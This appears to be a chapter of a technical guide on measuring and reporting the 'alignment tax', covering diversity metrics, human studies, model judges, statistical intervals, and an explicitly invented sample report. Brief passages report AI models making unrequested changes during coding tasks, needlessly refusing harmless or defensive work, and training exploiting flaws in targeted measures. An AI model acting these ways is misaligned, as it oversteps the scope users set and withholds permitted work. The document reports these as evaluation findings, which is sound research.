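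Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the distributions to match. It treats all changes alike, although "strongly agree" is closer to "agree" than to "strongly disagree". The Wasserstein distance also counts how many steps each answer has to move. With $m$ ordered options and $F(j)$ as the share of answers in the first $j$, it is:

$$W=\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\big|F_{\text{model}}(j)-F_{\text{people}}(j)\big|$$

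Suppose 30% of people strongly agree with a statement, 40% agree, 20% disagree and 10% strongly disagree.

| Model's answers, in the same order | Total variation | Wasserstein, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 50%, 20%, 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 20%, 40%, 20%, 20% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 25% each | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Always "agree" | 0.6 | 0.7 |

A model that always gives the most popular answer scores worse than one that picks at random. Evaluators should also report the score for random picking, because one model could outscore another just by being less certain.

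*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares three base models, Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Olmo 3, with their aligned versions under seven conditions. In all 21 cases, the base model was closer to the human answers on both Wasserstein distance and total variation. The base models beat random picking in 20 cases on Wasserstein distance but in only 11 on total variation, so they often put probability near the right options without getting the shares right. The aligned models' outputs were 8 to 14 times more alike in their word pairs, and raising the temperature didn't solve the problem.

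Base models do not represent the public accurately, though. In the same study, they shrank the differences between demographic groups to about 70% of their real size. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports that Mistral-7B's Wasserstein distance for Americans who did not finish high school fell from 0.134 to 0.094 after training on survey answers, compared with a human baseline of 0.043.

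An aligned model may also contain more information about the spread of opinion than its samples show. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of three ways to obtain a model's distribution, in which asking the model for the percentages came closest to the human answers.

### Should an assistant match the spread of human views?

Some uses clearly require a model to reflect the spread of human views. A researcher who simulates voters or customers with an aligned model may get the behaviour annotators would like to see instead of how people actually behave. There is also a case for preserving the spread in ordinary use. If millions of people ask the same model whether the school year should be longer and it always argues for the majority's position, almost none of them will see the minority's arguments, even though no single answer is wrong.

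On factual questions, however, much of the spread of human views is error. If 30% of people believe a myth, a model that matched them would repeat it to 30% of its users. After RLHF, GPT-4 got much better at avoiding the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. On such questions, a narrower distribution is an improvement if the model settles on the right answer and its confidence remains calibrated.

Matching the spread of human views is also a doubtful goal for questions of value. A model that draws its opinions in proportion to a survey gives each user one view at random, with no sign that others exist. An answer that sets out the main positions and says how many people hold each would usually be more useful. Yet a model that always answered this way would have a single-cluster rate of 100%, and a single-choice survey question would not measure the balance within its answer.

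Evaluators can test whether an aligned model still represents the spread of human views by asking it to estimate how opinion divides, make the best case for a minority position, and answer as a member of a particular group. They can then compare the results with the base model's and with survey data. A model that does these things well but gives one consistent answer by default still has the knowledge, and users can get it by asking. The loss is much harder for users to work around if the model can no longer describe the minority's view accurately even when asked.

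## What do human studies detect that automatic metrics miss?

Automatic metrics use an encoder, a classifier or a fixed rule to determine which outputs are alike or good. People can judge this directly, but their answers depend on what they see and what the evaluator asks them. The table shows how the results of different human studies change when a model starts giving nearly the same good output every time.

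| What people see | Usual question | How the collapse affects the result |
|---|---|---|
| One output, as in the study by Stein and colleagues | Is it real or generated? | No effect, or an improvement |
| One output from each model | Which do you prefer? | Often an improvement |
| Several outputs from each model | Which set varies more? | A loss |

### Why preference tests miss lost diversity

In a preference test, a rater sees one output from each model for the same prompt and picks the better one. Let $w(y)$ be the chance that output $y$ beats a random output of the base model. If the aligned model produces $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, its win rate is:

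$$W=\sum_y \pi(y)\,w(y)$$

The win rate is an average over single outputs, so it doesn't depend on how much the outputs differ. A model that always produces the output with the largest $w(y)$ gets the highest possible win rate. Suppose a base model draws many breeds when asked for a dog, and the aligned model always draws the same golden retriever, which raters prefer 80% of the time. A model that drew a hundred breeds equally well would also win 80% of the time, and adding more raters wouldn't reveal the difference.

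Human raters can reveal part of what alignment loses if they are asked about more than their preferences. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared four-line poems by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model with poems by two aligned versions. In 720 comparisons on four topics, raters chose the more original poem, the more pleasant poem or the one they preferred, each as a separate task. A base-model poem was rated the most original on all four topics but never the most pleasant. If the three models had been equally original, the base model would have won all four originality contests only about 1% of the time. Preference had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, so a preference test would have missed the difference in originality. The originality test doesn't measure variety across a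 model's poems, because raters judged individual poems and a model that always wrote the same original poem could win every contest.

### Telling raters what should vary

To judge diversity, raters need to see several outputs at once and know what kind of variation to look for. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025), using image sets whose correct ranking they had fixed in advance. They paired each of ten concepts with an attribute. For apples and colour, one set shows apples in different colours, another shows different fruits that are all red, and a third shows different fruits in different colours. The all-red set is the least diverse because only colour counts.

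Raters compared two sets of images and could choose one as more diverse, call them equally diverse or say that they couldn't answer. When the question didn't name an attribute, they agreed with the known answer 30.0% of the time for sets of four images and 26.7% for sets of eight, no better than chance. Naming the attribute raised agreement to 82.5% for sets of four and 53.3% for sets of eight. For sets of eight, agreement rose to 77.9% when raters first counted the different values of the attribute in each set, such as the number of colours.

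People can see variety and still produce these low figures. A rater who doesn't know that only colour counts can reasonably call a mixture of red fruits more diverse than a row of apples. Some of the known answers were also wrong. In one set of supposedly varied chairs, all the raters counted only three or four kinds, because materials such as iron and aluminium look alike in a picture.

For the main study, a language model suggested everyday concepts and attributes, such as trees and their species, and the researchers kept 86 pairs. Five image models each drew 20 pictures per pair, which the researchers combined at random into ten sets of eight. Twenty raters gave 24,591 judgments, including those from the pilot tests. The paper describes ten comparisons between every two models for each concept-attribute pair, with five ratings per comparison. That would total 43,000 ratings, so some comparisons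 must have had fewer than five. The raters agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

To compare two models, Albuquerque and colleagues took the most common rating for each pair of sets, then the most common result for each concept. They used a binomial test to check whether one model won significantly more than half the concepts. With 80 concepts and no ties, a model needs at least 50 wins for significance at the 5% level. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 did best, and neither was significantly worse than any other model. DALL·E 3 significantly beat only Imagen 2.5, while Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 didn't significantly beat any model.

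The binomial test shows how often one model is more varied than another, but not by how much. If an aligned model drew the same picture every time for 20 concepts but was slightly more varied than its base model on the other 60, it would win 60 to 20, a highly significant result, despite having lost all variety on a quarter of the concepts. Evaluators who study alignment should therefore also report the counts for each concept. The five models in this study were separate systems, not base and aligned versions of one model, so the results don't measure an alignment tax.

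Albuquerque and colleagues also checked the Vendi Score against their raters. Excluding ties, it matched the raters' choice about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Agreement rose to about 80% on the quarter of the data where the raters' counts for the two sets differed by more than four. Inception features worked well in these clear cases, probably because the less diverse set often contained near-copies of one picture. They did poorly on the sets with known answers, where something other than the named attribute could also vary. The Vendi Score can detect a severe collapse, but people are better at detecting a loss that affects only one attribute.

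Human raters can judge diversity against a reference set instead of a named attribute. In *RA-ClipScore* (2026), 29 participants chose which of two sets of nine generated images was closer in diversity to nine training images, and their overall agreement was 72.9%. If the reference images came from the base model, the same question could measure alignment's effect on diversity, but the answers wouldn't show which kind of variation had disappeared.

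### Repetition across language models

A language model's user normally sees one answer and can't tell how many other people received nearly the same one. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations. For 100 of these, they sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a query had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

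Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, show that such figures are high partly because the answers address the same question. Even pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The answers in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of their similarity does come from repetition. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 other models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river.

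People might be just as repetitive, since the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that language models had written most of the responses. The studies also don't compare base models with their aligned versions, so they don't show how much of the repetition comes from alignment.

### Can a model judge an alignment tax?

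Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgments, 18,750 of them ratings of single answers and 12,500 choices between two answers. Twenty-five people judged each item, and they often disagreed. Reward models and model judges (language models that score other models' outputs) matched the average human rating less closely when answers were of similar quality or raters disagreed.

Part of this drop is statistical. Suppose people's average ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and a model judge reproduces them with random errors that have the same standard deviation. The judge's scores then have a correlation of 0.71 with people's ratings. The correlation falls to 0.45 among answers whose ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.5, even though the judge's errors are no larger. But these errors matter for alignment, because training with a weak KL penalty magnifies small differences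 in reward.

Using several model judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five model judges with three human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives average correlations between pairs of raters.

| What they rated | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
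| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality, which has verifiable criteria | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people agreed with one another, but they agreed much less with people. Averaging more judges moved the scores towards the judges' shared opinion rather than the human one.

A judge can also look better than it is when it is compared with the average of several people's ratings, which is less noisy than one person's rating. For task quality, this raised the judges' correlation from 0.418 to 0.519, above the human level of 0.474. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with people on genre, tone and style slightly more than people agreed with one another. The paper says this may be because it compared the judge with the combined human rating.

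Model judges may do better on simpler judgments of diversity. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), GPT-4o and five people chose the more diverse of two sets of sentences. GPT-4o agreed with individual people 80.6% of the time. The people agreed with one another moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.45), or about 73% of the time if each set was chosen half the time.

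Automatic judges can also share the biases of the reward used in training. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version that Flow-GRPO had tuned on GenEval. For each of 398 prompts, people checked one image from the tuned model and the best of 16 base-model images, chosen by a vision-language model. They judged the tuned model's image correct more often, by 5.5 percentage points. On the same images, an object detector similar to the one used for the reward showed a gap almost twice as large, while a judge similar to the model that had picked the base images showed no gap.

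A model judge that resembles the reward model can exaggerate the gains from alignment and hide the losses. If both prefer polished poems, for example, the judge will count the loss of rougher, more original ones as an improvement. An evaluator who uses a model judge should choose one unrelated to the reward model and compare its judgments with people's on some of the same outputs, including ones on which people disagree.

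### When the loss appears in users' work

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested whether a model's lack of variety carries over into what people write with it. They hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 essays on ten topics. The writers worked alone on a third of the essays, with GPT-3 on another third and with InstructGPT on the rest. Both models suggested ways to continue the text, and writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from each.

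The researchers reduced each essay to its key points and measured how much these overlapped with the key points of other essays on the same topic. The average overlap was 0.154 for writers working alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant. The writers' own text was as varied as before, so the loss of variety came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed.

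The effect is small, and the significance test treats the essays' scores as independent, even though every pair of essays contributes to two scores. A separate permutation test also showed fewer distinct key points with InstructGPT, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But OpenAI built this version of InstructGPT from a newer base model than the study's GPT-3, so alignment may not explain the whole difference.

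Many other studies compare people who use an aligned model with people who work without one. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that access to a model's ideas made short stories more creative and enjoyable to readers, but also more similar to one another. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* describes brainstorming experiments by Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine participants who used ChatGPT each independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". A rater who saw only one of these toys could have found the name original. Without a base model for comparison, these studies can't show how much of the loss of diversity comes from alignment.

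The loss also depends on how people use the model. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026), 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote product pitches, half of them with GPT5-Mini. The model's complete drafts were strikingly similar, but participants recovered much of the variety by revising them. Rewarding originality instead of quality significantly increased the variety of pitches written with the model, though they remained less varied than pitches written without it. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), essays written with two assistants in different roles kept a wider variety of ideas than essays written with one. Tests of a model's raw outputs can therefore overstate the loss in finished work.

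### Limits of human studies

Human studies take a lot of time. Raters took an average of 32 seconds per comparison with the final version of the questions from Albuquerque and colleagues. At that rate, comparing one aligned model with its base on all 86 concepts, with ten comparisons per concept and five raters per comparison, would take about 38 hours of rating.

Small sets also miss rare outputs. If 1% of a base model's pictures show a particular kind of apple, a sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including one, and rearranging the same 20 pictures into ten sets doesn't raise that chance. A count of colours, like a count of meaning clusters, gives little information about how common each colour is.

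Recruiting reliable participants online is difficult too. In a mathematics experiment by Kumar and colleagues, only 315 of 614 recruits passed the attention and authenticity checks, and the researchers suspect automated agents were a major reason so many failed. If participants use chatbots to answer, a study meant to collect independent human judgments may partly measure the output of other aligned models.

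Naming an attribute makes ratings more reliable, but raters may then miss losses in attributes that nobody named. The study by Albuquerque and colleagues covers only food and drink, nature, and human-made objects, so it would not detect the nearly identical faces that some tuned image models produce. *T-DIG* (2026) instead gets its attributes from 58 users, who generated images and asked for the kinds of variation they wanted, producing 405 prompt-attribute pairs. Other people then scored sets of four images on how much they varied in the requested attribute and how well they matched the prompt. But users may not request variation they take for granted. Evaluators could also show people many outputs from the base and aligned models, ask them to describe any differences, and then test those differences on new prompts.

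## How should an alignment tax be reported?

An alignment tax of 5 points could be a serious loss, a harmless one or a chance result. To tell these apart, a reader needs to know which model the developers started from, what they tested and how uncertain the figure is. The table lists what a report should contain.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The base model and the training stage | A base model that was already tuned hides the losses from earlier stages |
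| The losses that matter and the largest acceptable size of each, chosen before testing | Afterwards, it is easy to call any loss small or unimportant |
| Gain and loss at several training strengths | A single version shows only one of the possible trade-offs |
| Temperature, guidance, prompts, answer length and sample sizes | Each can change a score while the weights stay the same |
| Every training run, with at least three per method | Two runs of the same recipe can point in opposite directions |
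| Some measures that the training did not target | Training can exploit the flaws of a measure it targets |
| Results by subject, including the worst | Gains in one subject can hide losses in another |
| An interval for each change | A drop that is not significant can still be large |
| Results with and without added filters | A filter can block good answers from a model that has lost no skill |

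### Gain and loss at several strengths

Developers can align a model more or less strongly by changing the KL penalty or the length of training. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, use a cheap way to explore different strengths without training a new model for each. They blend the scores (logits) that the base and aligned models give to each possible next token:

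$$\pi_\lambda=\mathrm{softmax}\big[\lambda\,h_{\text{aligned}}+(1-\lambda)\,h_{\text{base}}\big]$$

The blend is the base model at $\lambda=0$ and the aligned model at $\lambda=1$. It approximates a model trained with the penalty $\beta/\lambda$, so $\lambda=2$ corresponds to half the original penalty.

The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The base model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, and they aligned it with DPO by training one added layer. The win rate, corrected for length, is how often a model judge prefers the answers to those of a reference model. Each MT-Bench item is a question and a follow-up, and a model judge scores each answer out of 10.

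| λ | Win rate | First answer | Follow-up | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4% | 7.43 | 7.01 | 7.22 |
| 0.5 | 14.2% | 8.17 | 7.53 | 7.85 |
| 1 | 25.7% | 8.21 | 6.70 | 7.46 |
| 1.5 | 30.7% | 8.48 | 5.94 | 7.21 |
| 2 | 31.0% | 8.51 | 5.58 | 7.05 |

At $\lambda=0.5$, the model is better than its base on every measure. At 1.5, its first answers score about one point higher than the base model's on MT-Bench and its follow-ups about one point lower. The average is therefore almost the same as the base model's, and a developer who published only that average would report no tax. Going from 1.5 to 2 adds almost nothing to the win rate and lowers follow-up scores by a further 0.36 points.

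Stronger alignment does not always cause this loss. The other three models in the study answered follow-ups better than their base models at every strength. When Zhu and colleagues blended Qwen2.5-7B with a version in which DPO had changed all the layers, its answers to follow-ups scored 8.28 at $\lambda=2$. The added layer may therefore be responsible for the loss.

A curve can also show how much computation each answer takes, which is how Leike proposed to express the tax. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues realigned a small reasoning model towards a version trained further on mathematics. At $\lambda=1.5$, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 30% to 41% and answers were 36% shorter. At $\lambda=10$, accuracy fell back to about 30% and answers were less than half their original length.

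### Settings that can look like a loss

Two models can differ in randomness even when sampled at the same temperature. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results. Suppose a base model chooses between two words with probabilities of 67% and 33%, and the aligned model with 80% and 20%. At $T=2$, the aligned model's ratio falls from 4:1 to 2:1, which matches the base model at $T=1$. Users could therefore undo this loss of randomness by raising the temperature.

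In practice, a higher temperature also produces more mistakes, and in the earlier experiments on mathematics and survey answers it restored little of what training had removed. The fairest comparison is to run both models at several temperatures and plot quality against diversity. If the base model is more diverse at every level of quality, temperature can't explain the loss. For image models, evaluators can vary guidance instead of temperature.

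Reasoning effort, which sets how long a model works on a task, can reverse a comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 compares the model with its predecessor, Fable 5, on a coding test called FrontierCode. Fable 5.1 did slightly better at low and medium effort but worse at high effort, where it made more changes that nobody had requested. The test counts any change outside the task as a failure, even a helpful one.

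Answer length can have a large effect too. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to write shorter, plainer answers in Korean. The median length fell from more than 1,300 characters to about 150. In answers about investments, the share of expected warnings, such as the risk of losing money, fell by about 22 percentage points.

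Han then told both models how long their answers should be. The gap shrank to 3–5 points at 400 and 800 characters, and at 100 and 200 it was too small to distinguish from zero. It narrowed largely because the base model also left out warnings when it had to be brief, so most of the original drop comes from the trained model's shorter answers. But users who don't specify a length will still see far fewer warnings from the trained model, so a report should give the gap both with and without a set length. Evaluators should also log which model produced each answer. Han acknowledges that the stored records can't prove which model did so in the tests of investment warnings.

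### Why one training run is not enough

Han also tested the models on 8,139 questions about social groups. These questions don't contain enough information for an answer, so the correct response is "unknown". The base model chose a different answer 18.6% of the time. The table shows how this share changed, in percentage points, after training on three kinds of example answer.

| Example answers | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
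|---|---|---|---|
| Short and plain | +1.3 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Original long answers | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Short, with doubts and questions kept | −0.6 | +1.7 | −2.5 |

The first two rows used the same prompts and training recipe, so the 2.3-point gap between their averages comes from the example answers, not from further training itself. A single run for the last row could have supported either conclusion.

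Three runs still leave a lot of uncertainty. There are only 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, so a permutation test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, even when the groups don't overlap. Publishing every run is therefore better than publishing an average with a p-value.

Han also shows why rules should be fixed in advance. To test whether short examples had caused the change, Han trained another set of models on the original answers cut to the same length. Han decided beforehand that a result in the range of the short, plain examples would point to length, one in the range of the long answers would point to the rewriting, and one in between would leave the question open. The average was −0.5, between the two ranges, so Han reported the question as unresolved. Without the rule, Han might have been tempted to claim that length explained part of the effect.

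A model's number format can affect its results more than the training under study. One model's 4-bit version answered these questions 3.1 points more often than its 16-bit version, which is more than twice the largest change from the short, plain examples. Both models in a before-and-after comparison should therefore use the same number format and serving software.

### Intervals and equivalence tests

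Suppose a base model and its aligned version answer the same 1,000 questions. The aligned model loses $b=60$ correct answers and gains $c=45$, so accuracy changes by −1.5 points. Because the questions are the same, the standard error depends only on the answers that changed:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This gives a standard error of 1.02 points and a 95% interval from about −3.5 to +0.5 points. If the base model's accuracy was 80% and the evaluator treated the two tests as independent, the interval would be wider, from −5.1 to +2.1.

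The interval includes zero, so the drop is not statistically significant. But it also includes a loss of 3.5 points, so the result is not evidence that the tax is negligible. To show that a tax is small, the developer needs to set an equivalence margin, the largest acceptable loss, before measuring. An equivalence test starts by assuming a change at least as large as the margin, whereas an ordinary test assumes no change. When only losses matter, the one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test, succeeds if the whole interval lies above the negative of the margin. With a margin of 2 points, the model in the example fails because the interval extends below −2.

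With 20,000 questions and the same proportions of lost and gained answers, the interval would run from −1.9 to −1.1. The drop would be statistically significant, but the developer could also say it was smaller than 2 points. Whether 2 points is a sensible margin depends on the use, since it might be fine for film trivia but far too generous for drug doses.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Han's 8,139 questions came from only 264 templates, and questions from the same template share their wording. In a test that treated the questions as independent, all three models trained on short, plain examples differed significantly from the base model. When Han resampled whole templates instead of single questions, only the first of the three did. The gap between these three models and the ones trained on long answers remained significant.

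An evaluator should also retest the worst subject on new questions to measure the size of its loss, because some of the measured loss may be due to chance. Suppose a model is tested on 20 subjects, the measured change in each has a standard error of 2 points, and alignment changed nothing. The worst subject will still show a loss of about 3.7 points on average.

### A published table, read critically

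In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose preference data that reduces the alignment tax. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO to be more helpful, using all the data, a random 5% or the 5% their method selected. The table gives the original scores and the changes, in percentage points.

| Test | Before | All data | Random 5% | Selected 5% |
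|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.78 | −2.56 | −0.56 | −0.32 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 80.55 | −9.87 | −0.35 | −2.07 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 83.62 | −2.05 | −0.51 | −0.77 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 66.46 | −3.66 | −7.31 | −1.83 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.91 | −8.64 | −1.74 | +0.69 |
| Average of the five | 76.86 | −5.35 | −2.09 | −0.86 |
| Alignment | 61.64 | +3.76 | +3.16 | +4.61 |

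The starting model was already aligned. Meta had tuned it to follow instructions and chat, though the paper sometimes calls it "pre-trained". The 5.35 points are therefore the tax of a further round of alignment, and exclude anything Llama 3.1 lost when Meta first tuned it.

The average also hides how uneven the loss is. MMLU fell by less than 3 points and instruction following by almost 10, so training meant to make the model more helpful made it worse at doing what users ask. Another model trained on the same data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, lost only 2.31 points on average, but instruction following again fell the most, by 5.99 points.

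The alignment score is the share of 2,354 response pairs in which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. These pairs come from the same dataset as the training pairs, and nobody judges the model's own answers. The gain of 3.76 points means that the model ranked about 89 more pairs correctly, but it doesn't show whether users prefer its answers. Kim and colleagues state their goal as maximising the gain minus the loss, which gives a point of gain and a point of loss equal weight.

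Some of the changes could be chance. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the drop of 7.31 points after training on a random 5% of the data is a net loss of 12 problems, which accounts for 70% of the average loss in that column. Training on all the data lost only six, and it would be odd for twenty times as much data to do half the damage. If the before and after tests are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the HumanEval change after training on all the data is −14 to +7 points. For GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, the interval is about −12 to −6, so this trained model did get worse at GSM8K.

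Kim and colleagues say that always choosing the most probable token removes randomness from their metrics. This removes the randomness of sampling, but another training run or another set of questions could still give different results. The table has one figure per method and no intervals.

The study also follows good practice by giving results for each test and plotting gain against loss for five values of $\beta$, from 0.01 to 0.5. Even the random 5% is informative, because it produced 84% of the full gain with 39% of the average loss. However, Kim and colleagues used examples from the general benchmarks both to choose the selection method's settings and to select the data, so these benchmarks are not fully independent tests of the method. A sixth benchmark, not used for either purpose, would strengthen the evidence for it.

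### The cost of training and the cost of filters

A deployed model's losses can come from its weights or from safeguards around them, such as a system prompt or a filter that blocks requests. On any one test, the total change is the sum of the two:

$$\text{total change}=(\text{aligned}-\text{base})+(\text{aligned with safeguards}-\text{aligned})$$

Anthropic now publishes some figures for the second part. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable, the version for general use, has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that a footnote attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards, even though the tasks are not about cybersecurity.

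Anthropic gives standard errors of 1.6–2 points for these scores. If the errors are independent, the 5.1-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 10. Both versions attempted the same tasks, so publishing the results for each task would allow a better estimate.

Without such a comparison, users can mistake a filter for a weaker model. paddo describes complaints in July that Fable 5 had got worse. An outside benchmark showed that the weights had not changed and that a filter was passing the hardest tasks to another model, Opus 4.8.

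The system card also shows the effect of a system prompt on needless refusals. Anthropic tested the model on harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, first without a system prompt and then with the one used on its website.

| Fable 5.1 | Without system prompt | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |

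This is a good way to report a safeguard because it shows the gain and the loss together. But Anthropic ran these tests without the filters it uses in production, so users may see more than 0.34% of harmless requests blocked. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.1's filters block much less defensive programming work than Fable 5's did, but more than Claude Opus 5's do.

Capability lost in training is harder to find. The system card's summary of capabilities compares Fable 5.1 with earlier Claude models and with GPT-5.6 Sol, not with an earlier stage of its own training. A new model can beat its predecessor on every test and still have lost skills during alignment. Anthropic has a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which it used in a test of influence campaigns. Running the capability tests on this version as well would help to show what the model loses when it is trained to be harmless,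 though not what it loses when the pretrained model is trained to be helpful.

For now, outsiders can measure what a model loses in training mainly for open models whose developers release several training stages, as Olmo's do. Anthropic's newer models can still be compared with and without safeguards, because *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) confirms that the safeguards are the only difference.

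### An invented sample report

Everything in this sample is invented, including the model, Kestrel-8B.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Base model | Kestrel-8B after supervised fine-tuning |
| Stage | DPO on 40,000 preference pairs, three training runs |
| Losses named before training | School mathematics, reading German, variety of stories |
| Margins | 2 points on any test of skill, 10% for the variety of stories |
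| Settings | Temperature 0.7, limit of 2,000 tokens, same prompts and 16-bit weights for both models |
| Choice of run | The team chose run 1 for release before testing |
| Gain | People preferred the aligned model's answer in 63% of 1,000 comparisons (95% interval 60–66%) |
| Needless refusals | 0.2% of 2,000 harmless requests before DPO, 0.9% after, 2.4% with filters |

The team released the version with $\beta=0.1$.

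| Version | Preferred over base | Mathematics | German | Effective number of stories in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 80.0% | 71.0% | 7.0 |
| β = 0.3 | 57% | 80.2% | 70.6% | 6.7 |
| β = 0.1 | 63% | 79.6% | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| β = 0.03 | 65% | 77.9% | 64.8% | 4.0 |

The variety of stories fell by 13% (95% interval 9–17%), so the team can't claim the loss is within its margin. Chemistry was the worst of 20 other subjects. The figures below come from a second test with new questions. Of the 41 chemistry answers lost in training, 22 were refusals.

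| Test of the released version | Questions | Lost | Gained | Change (95% interval) | Other two runs | Is the loss under 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4,000 | 130 | 114 | −0.4 (−1.2 to +0.4) | −0.6, −0.1 | Yes |
| German | 2,000 | 96 | 60 | −1.8 (−3.0 to −0.6) | −1.2, −2.3 | Not shown |
| Chemistry, effect of training | 500 | 41 | 16 | −5.0 (−7.9 to −2.1) | −4.2, −5.6 | No |
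| Chemistry, further effect of filters | 500 | 9 | 0 | −1.8 (−3.0 to −0.6) | Not tested | Not shown |
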